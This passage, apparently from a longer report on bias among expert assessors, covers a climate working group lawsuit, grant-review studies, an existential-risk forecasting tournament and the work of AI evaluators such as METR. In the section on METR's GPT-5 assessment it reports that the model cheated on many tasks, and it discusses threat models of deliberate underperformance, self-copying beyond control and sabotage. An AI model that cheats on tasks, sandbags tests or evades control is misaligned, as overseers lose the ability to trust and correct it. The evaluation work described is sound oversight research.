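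The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, conducted and funded their own review, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (September 2025). They concluded that the evidence of current and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute" and that much of what had been uncertain in 2009 was now settled. A sceptic could reply that the Academies and the 85 reviewers belong to the community whose judgement is in question. This is a fair objection to relying on their overall verdict, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the group misquoted an abstract.

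### The lawsuit

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires outside groups that advise the government to have balanced membership and work in public, but this group had met at least 18 times in secret. The department disbanded it the next month. On 17 September, Judge William Young ruled that the act applied, but he refused an injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable injury (Mealey's, *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025)). The government later stopped contesting the violation, and on 30 January 2026 Young declared that the government had broken the law. He did not rule on whether the science was right.

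The case also forced the department to release the group's emails. In Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), the plaintiffs quote an official who told the members to "provide an update on the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". Other messages discussed the EPA's deadline and its plan to use the group's work in its rule. The quoted instruction does not dictate a conclusion, but the department had little need to dictate one after choosing these five members. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding on legal grounds that did not depend on the group's report.

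In July 2026 the administration appointed another critic, the geologist and climate sceptic Matthew Wielicki, to run the programme that produces the National Climate Assessment (Waldman, *The administration has a new climate change office*, 2026). It also plans to amend the assessment published in 2023, which went through several rounds of public review, as former heads of the programme point out in *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (Climate.us, 2026). Some of the dismissed scientists are continuing their work outside the government (SEJ, *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway*, 2026).

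### What the opposite commitment changed

Most of the five had spent their careers in climate or atmospheric research, and Christy had been a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report. Wright chose them for their views, so their agreement is not evidence of what experts think. According to a letter to him published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, a random draw of five climate scientists would be exceedingly unlikely to include even one who denied human-caused climate change or its risks. That is a little strong, because if 3 per cent of climate scientists held such views, a draw of five would include at least one of them 14 per cent of the time. But all five would hold them only about once in 40 million draws.

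The critics' commitment made them emphasise known faults more than it helped them find new ones, although hostile assessors might still notice faults that friendly ones overlook. They objected to two real faults, extreme emissions scenarios and models that warm too quickly, but mainstream scientists had published both criticisms years before. Dessler and Kopp replied that scenarios are supposed to cover a wide range, but that does not excuse the studies that treated the highest one as the expected future.

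Prendergast's hostile officials stay fair because their agency can make them hand over everything they find. Here the agency wanted the slant, and nobody independent could make the group include the evidence it had left out. The group also had only five members and about two months to cover a field that normally takes hundreds of authors several years to assess. Five enthusiasts for climate policy would probably have produced a bad report under those conditions too, so we cannot blame all of the actual report's faults on its members' views.

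An earlier project shows that a sceptic can check climate science well. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the quality of the global temperature records, set up a team to build a new record. A foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch paid part of the cost, and Curry joined the team. The team's results closely matched the existing records, including the one from East Anglia, and Muller publicly changed his mind. His team had a narrow question, used nearly all the available data and published its methods, so its members' opinions could affect the results much less than they could in a general review of the literature.

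One of the five has told Andrew Dessler, who co-led the scientists' review, that a revised report now exists. Dessler (2026), in *The Fix is Still In*, calls the original fossil-fuel propaganda, so he is hardly neutral, but his procedural point applies to assessors whatever their views. Authors naturally dismiss criticism that would require a lot of work to address, and journals deal with this by giving an independent editor the power to refuse publication. The IPCC's review editors are supposed to have a similar role, but they did not stop the claim about 2035.

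## Studies of how experts judge their own field

The overseers of nuclear power, virology and climate science had different duties, employers and political pressures, so their histories cannot show how background alone affects judgement. Studies of grant reviewers come closer, because a funding agency puts thousands of applications through the same procedure and some reviewers work much nearer to an applicant's subject than others. But grant reviewers mostly judge whether research is promising, and a reviewer who is strict about that can still fail to notice that a proposal is dangerous.

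### Favouritism and knowledge at the NIH

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) found that reviewers at the NIH favour work like their own but are also better at telling which of that work is good. Li set out to separate these two effects, which critics of insider review often conflate. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method at length and covers 93,558 applications for the agency's main research grant between 1992 and 2005.

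Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would have been misleading. Instead, she compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members, and looked at how many of those members were "permanent", meaning they served four-year terms. Permanent members have more influence because they usually assess eight to ten applications in detail, while temporary members assess one or two. The two groups are otherwise similar, and many scientists serve in both roles at different times.

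Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish it whether or not they get the money. She found the papers each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations they later received.

In simplified form, she then estimated

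$$\text{chance of funding} = a_0 + a_1 R + a_2 (R \times Q) + a_3 Q + \dots,$$

where R is closeness to permanent members, Q is the quality of the application, and the dots stand for other influences, including the total number of close reviewers. If closeness helps good and bad applications equally, the help appears in a₁, which measures favouritism. If closeness makes the committee respond more strongly to quality, that appears in a₂, which measures expertise.

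In the draft of Li's paper, favouritism from one more close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about half a percentage point, from an average of 21.4 per cent. To gain as much on merit, an application would have had to be about a quarter of a standard deviation better. Expertise also mattered. An extra 100 later citations went with a rise of 0.67 percentage points in the chance of funding if the applicant's one close reviewer was temporary, and 1.09 points if that reviewer was permanent. The rise was thus more than 50 per cent larger with a permanent reviewer, though Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, cite a later version of Li's paper in which the improvement was 30 per cent.

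Li then calculated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members as if they were strangers. About 2.7 per cent of the decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a loss of around 3 per cent for the published version of the study. The benefit of expertise was therefore only slightly larger than the harm from favouritism, and Li writes in the published abstract that it "weakly" dominates.

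These committees were lenient towards work like their own when their decisions are measured against later citations. However, the people who cite a paper mostly belong to the same field as the people who funded it. Li acknowledges that if a whole field overrates its established names, the citations will make favouritism look like good judgement. The NIH had also barred applicants' co-authors, colleagues and former supervisors from taking part, so her estimate covers intellectual sympathy and looser acquaintance but leaves out the close friendships that most worry critics of regulators.

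The choice of committee mattered more than close ties did. At the median committee, raising an application's quality by one standard deviation increased its chance of funding by 6.3 per cent, and ignoring close ties would have cut that to 4.7 per cent. At a committee at the 75th percentile, the increase was 13.3 per cent. In at least the bottom quarter of committees, better applications were less likely to win, perhaps because those committees had another goal, such as helping new investigators.

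### An experiment with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found evidence of the opposite in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They took over the first round of a real grant competition at an American medical school for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The competition drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author. They recruited 142 senior and junior researchers, about a third of whom had published on the disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

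A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's publications. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals whose keywords overlapped more with their own. The closest and most distant reviewers differed by about one point on a ten-point scale, which is large given that scores for the same proposal already varied widely. Reviewers were assigned at random, so better proposals could not have gone systematically to more distant reviewers.

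Boudreau and colleagues favor the explanation that specialists give lower scores because they notice more, and most of what they notice beyond the obvious is wrong with the proposal. Anyone can see that a cure would be valuable, but it takes a specialist to see that the proposed test won't work. The results don't fit the explanation that reviewers mark down rivals out of self-interest. If they did, the penalty should have been especially heavy for the closest proposals, or for close proposals with a new idea that threatened the reviewer's own work. The study found neither pattern. Scores fell steadily as closeness increased, and they fell in much the same way for senior and junior reviewers.

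The reviewers were harsher about their own subject, but nobody knows how good the 150 proposals really were, so the specialists may have been right and the more distant reviewers too generous. Specialists seemed to distinguish more finely among the best proposals, which is some evidence for this. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewer's score instead of the average would have moved each by about 32 places.

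Proposals that combined keywords in unusual ways also scored lower, mainly those in the most novel fifth. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas that don't fit what they know, though they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If reviewers do misjudge such ideas, the same could happen in safety reviews, where unfamiliar dangers also have to be explained to people trained on familiar ones.

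### Closeness to a subject and closeness to a person

The two studies measured different kinds of closeness, which may be enough to explain why they disagree. Reviewers usually know the work they cite and often admire it, but they may never have heard of someone who shares their keywords, and in the experiment they could not have known who that person was.

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues | Gallo and colleagues |
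|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as close | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Reviewer and proposal shared keywords | Reviewer rated own expertise on the topic |
| Did reviewers know the applicant's name? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who judged | A committee, after discussion | Individuals, alone | Individuals, alone |
| Were reviewers assigned at random? | No | Yes | No |
| Check on quality | Later citations | None | None |
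| Effect of closeness | More likely to get funding | Lower scores | Lower scores |

Gallo and colleagues analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, in which reviewers knew the applicants' names and rated their own knowledge of the topic. The more expert reviewers were still harsher, with a gap of 0.84 points on a five-point scale between the most and least expert, so revealing names was not enough to reverse the effect. Knowing the names may have weakened the effect, because expertise made less difference to the scores when the reviewer or the applicant was senior, and senior people are more likely to know each other's work. The most likely remaining reasons for Li's opposite result are the personal tie and the committee discussion, but no experiment has varied both while holding the topic constant.

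Other funders' records offer hints about the effect of personal ties. In *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, an analysis of 38,250 reviews at the Swiss National Science Foundation, reviewers whom the applicants had nominated gave an average score of 5.12, compared with 4.43 from reviewers whom the foundation chose. The gap shows how much applicants can gain by having a say in who reviews them, though it doesn't measure friendship alone, because applicants naturally nominate people they expect to like their work.

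Specialists are not always harsh reviewers either. In the small open-science competitions that *Community review* examined, scores rose slightly with the reviewer's expertise. Reviewers who had entered competing projects gave much lower scores than other reviewers, which suggests that rivalry can lower scores when the reviewer wants the same prize.

These are all average tendencies and predict little about a particular verdict. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Lasting differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in how much they disagreed. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their subject knowledge disagreed with each other slightly more than ordinary panel members did.

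A virologist on a gain-of-function panel would know the topic and quite possibly the applicant, so she would probably feel both of these pressures. The grant studies suggest that knowing the topic would make her more critical of the methods, while respect for the applicant would make her kinder. Prendergast's theory would predict the greater criticism only from officials who cared about finding faults. The grant studies don't estimate which effect would be stronger when the panel is judging whether the virus could escape.

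### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

People who study a danger might err differently from people who build a technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the largest comparison of the first group's estimates with other people's, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that 89 experts on threats to humanity took part, along with 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked from June to October, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

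The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100, with the experts' column showing specialists in the danger concerned:

| Danger | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
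| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts gave higher figures in every case. Their figures for catastrophe were two to six times as high, and their figures for extinction ranged from about seven times as high for nuclear weapons to a hundred times as high for engineered pathogens. The groups nearly agreed about the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic in general.

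The participants stopped updating these figures on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many would presumably answer differently today.

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce agreed estimates. In most categories the two groups did not agree, and after months of paid argument they were almost as far apart as before.

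The gap alone cannot show that the experts were severe. It would look the same if the superforecasters were lenient, for instance because they were used to questions where the safest forecast is that little will change.

### Who was right in the short run

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or continued the existing trend.

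On AI, however, the experts were clearly closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
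| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, the superforecasters much more so. The four questions were far from independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single question, the results were only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the questions had been independent, the ratio would have been about 65.

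Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

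The experts' success on AI is therefore better evidence about the speed of progress than about its danger. Someone could correctly predict that a machine would win a mathematics medal and wrongly predict that such machines would kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. The participants who were most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events would soon have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

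The next large group of questions will be due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent. The answer will again concern what AI can do, and extinction estimates for 2100 will remain untested.

### Do worried people become experts, or experts become worried?

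An expert on a danger may have become worried by studying it, or she may have chosen to study it because she was already worried. Other people have much more reason to adopt her estimate in the first case, since they might reach it too if they knew what she knows.

*The Quality of Expertise*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, explains how researchers' choice of subject can bias a whole field even if everyone is honest. People research a question because they expect the work to be fruitful. Even if people's expectations are right on average, those who choose a particular question will tend to overrate it. The argument is about the value of research, but it extends easily to danger, because few people would spend a career on a threat they considered trivial.

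Suppose 100 students are equally well informed about some technology. Eighty think it has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and 20 think the chance is 8 per cent, so the average is 2 per cent. Only the 20 worried students go on to study the danger, and the evidence they find is reassuring enough to halve their estimate to 4 per cent. These 20 are now the field's experts, and their estimate is eight times that of the other 80 students, even though studying the danger made each expert less worried.

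Something like this probably affected the tournament. About 42 per cent of its experts and 9 per cent of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to work on threats to humanity. Many of those experts had presumably heard the arguments for alarm before they became experts.

But selection by worry does not fully explain AI experts' concern about extinction. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, most of whom had trained to build AI rather than study its dangers. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, no lower than the tournament experts' figure for extinction. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer the survey, and the two questions differed, but the result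 still shows substantial concern among people who chose the field out of enthusiasm.

Selection could also produce that result, if people enter the field because they believe AI will be very powerful. That belief raises both the benefit they expect and the harm they fear, so the same person can become committed both to the technology and to preventing the harm. The same belief would also explain why the tournament's AI experts gave higher probabilities to both rapid progress and disaster. So far, events have supported their forecasts of progress.

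The opposite possibility, that studying a risk makes people worry about it, has had only weak tests. The superforecasters spent months reading and debating the experts' arguments and barely changed their forecasts. In a smaller follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. At the end, the worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement, but even the best would have closed only a small part of the gap.

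So a few months of exposure to the arguments does not make sceptics worried. Years of technical work might, but to find out, researchers would have to record students' estimates of the risk before they choose a speciality and ask them again a decade later, including those who have left the field. If people who became less worried tended to leave, a survey of the remaining experts would overstate how much technical work increases worry.

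### The case nobody has tested

None of these studies tests how reviewers judge a developer whose worry about a danger they share. Li's reviewers shared an applicant's scientific interests, and a successful application could raise the standing of their own field. Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names, so their reviewers could not have trusted or distrusted any of them. The tournament's experts estimated how dangerous the world was, not whether any company was behaving safely.

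Sharing a worry with the company's safety staff could make such a reviewer either more lenient or more critical. She might trust the staff because they fear the same danger, and so accept a weak safeguard. Or she might have thought about the danger so much that she spots the weakness at once, as the specialists seem to have done in the medical school experiment.

Researchers could adapt the test for cultural capture, in which reviewers read identical files under different names. They would also vary how much concern about catastrophe the developer expresses, and plant faults in its safety report. The planted faults would let them distinguish a lenient reviewer from one who had read a good report.

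## The record of AI evaluators so far

Nobody has tested AI evaluators by giving them identical files under different names, so the best evidence about them is what they have published. Few of their published judgements are detailed enough to examine, and most of those come from METR, which has about 35 employees. Any pattern in them may therefore reflect the habits of one small organisation.

### Ties to the developers

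METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. It lists foundations, philanthropic funds, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters, and it earns a little by advising the European AI Office. Several of these funds give mainly to prevent catastrophes, which could make METR stricter.

Some of the evaluators' funding may have come indirectly from people with a stake in a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for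 METR, but cannot prove it. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also helped fund Apollo Research at its start and had once given money to OpenAI.

People move between the evaluators and the companies. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it had hired an economist from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute has also recruited senior staff from developers. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Kwak would expect cultural capture under these conditions.

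METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. It applied this policy in 2026, when a member of its team assessing Anthropic discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By comparison, Japan's nuclear regulators are barred from taking industry jobs even after they leave.

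Developers also decide what evaluators can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets the financial condition, although Gyges points out that its free computing credits would be worth a lot of money. No evaluator of unreleased models can fully meet the operational condition.

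### Estimates of the danger

In August 2025 METR published an assessment of three ways OpenAI's GPT-5 might lead to a catastrophe: by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, by surviving and copying itself outside anyone's control, or by sabotaging AI development and misleading the people testing it. METR judged all three unlikely.

The judgement rested partly on the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, with a range from roughly one hour to four and a half. A model that often fails at tasks that take a person an afternoon could hardly run a secret campaign lasting months.

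That argument would fail if GPT-5 had deliberately done badly on the tests. METR therefore used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the review made deliberate underperformance look unlikely but revealed many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered questions on an "assurance checklist", which increased METR's confidence that the tests were not misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

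No catastrophe followed, but probably none would have followed even if the risk had been ten times higher. METR's judgement looks sound given the evidence it had, though some of that evidence was OpenAI's own account of its model.

A month earlier, METR had published a trial in which AI looked less useful than almost everyone expected. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

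The trial showed that programmers could badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work. It covered only the tools of early 2025 and people who knew their code unusually well, so it could not show that AI slowed programmers in general. Forum users have since cited the trial to challenge reports by Anthropic staff that AI had doubled their productivity, as in the thread *wunan's shortform*.

METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part before took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Some people shared the 18 per cent figure as proof of a productivity boost. Bowley (2026) objects in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR itself had called the data too compromised to be reliable.

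Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and others withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped them most. Leaving out those tasks makes the measured benefit too small. METR therefore changed the design, and soon wrote about how AI "accelerates software developers" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The first result may have been right for its time, but anyone still using it as a guide to AI in late 2026 would underestimate the danger of rapid progress.

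The third example concerns biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported that AI did not significantly help novices complete a set of laboratory tasks. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up.

In a randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

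The trial had only nine successes, so it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further through the steps. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not claim that AI gives novices no help, which would be a lenient reading of these results.

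Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and kept the investigators from knowing who had used AI while they assessed the results. Those precautions would have made it hard to favour either answer, even if the industry funding had created a bias towards a reassuring one.

All three findings were less frightening than many people who worry about AI would have predicted. One of Downs's zealots would have been reluctant to publish them, so they are some evidence against the idea that concern about AI makes evaluators exaggerate. They would be stronger evidence if we knew which studies evaluators had started but not published.

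### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's arguments than of its models. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it considers the danger from its models acceptable, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research. Those sections matter because AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought that a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse and poorly framed, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate research fully. According to METR's *Updated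 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's planned revisions did not change this verdict.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In it, the company's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

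METR could read the private version because it was working inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Their findings appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

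Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The main evidence they could publish was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4.

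METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of that figure, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

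METR was reassuring about the danger but criticised Anthropic's candour, using the company's own private estimate as the baseline. Nobody has a baseline nearly as firm for the chance of catastrophe.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026) judged that it had in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

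The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period, which would make the later speed-up look too large. The policy also requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI. If progress doubled and AI produced 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone multiplied the rate by 1.8, and whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads "attributable".

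METR does not seem to have set out to find this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If Mowshowitz is right, evidence from inside the company made worried people more worried. Researchers who study expert forecasters have rarely been able to observe this effect.

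### What readers are allowed to see

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of bottlenecks that might slow it down. METR could say where redactions mattered, and wrote that they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

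The company said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is a serious one for anyone who fears rapid AI progress, as METR does. But two organisations with the same fear agreed on what outsiders should not see, or at least one deferred to the other.

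Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so this doesn't show that Anthropic suppressed an unwelcome one. But the check would have given more direct evidence of the company's priorities than its statements do.

The terms have varied a good deal from one assessment to the next:

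| Assessment | Main evidence | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | METR's tests, the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers | OpenAI had to approve publication |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly information from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off the final version |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
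| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, starting November 2026 | Models, training data, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's (2026) evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, along with a few tests of its own over ten working days. American nuclear inspectors similarly depended on company records before Three Mile Island. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on even less evidence, using only Anthropic's report. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

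A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. METR has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR has ever softened a sentence for that reason.

Redactions have not always mattered so much. In early 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions it marked, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions.

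OpenAI's newer agreements, signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, have another restriction. Apollo's team of six may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

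Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that readers can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra doubts that anyone can properly audit developers' safety claims yet, because the claims are too vague and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If so, it is too early to call an evaluator's overall verdict lenient or severe, though readers can still judge whether the evaluator described the evidence fairly.

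### The charge of leniency

Evaluators rarely say whether a developer should release a model. METR has called risks low or unlikely, which is different from judging that the benefits justify them. The broadest criticism of evaluators as lenient is that they leave it to the companies to judge whether a release is justified.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think that evaluations do harm. They argued that testing for dangerous abilities is useful only if somebody stops a model that has them, that no law required this, and that no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or restricted a model. They also object that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because a company may carry on until someone shows that its model is dangerous. At Tsuruga, by contrast, a Japanese power company had to show that the fault under its reactor was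 not active.

Finally, they complain that evaluators are not independent. They point to former colleagues, friendships and past housemates, and say insiders have privately admitted that they can't publicly criticise developers without losing access to the developers' models. Readers may then take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent.

Defenders of evaluations reply that workable tests must exist before laws can require them. The US Food and Drug Administration did not gain the power to require proof that medicines worked until 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker regulation. Evaluators could be doing similar groundwork. The defenders also say that experts in a small field are bound to know one another, as financial regulators know bankers, and that critics should point to biased decisions instead of old friendships. The campaigners answer that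 friendships are still evidence, particularly when outsiders can't see most of the decisions.

Both are partly right. An evaluator who has shared a house with a company's chief executive is more likely to be biased, but nobody can say by how much, and the connection doesn't prove that any published finding was wrong. The risk of losing access, which METR has acknowledged, is a more specific worry, and a developer could use it even against an evaluator with no friends at the company.

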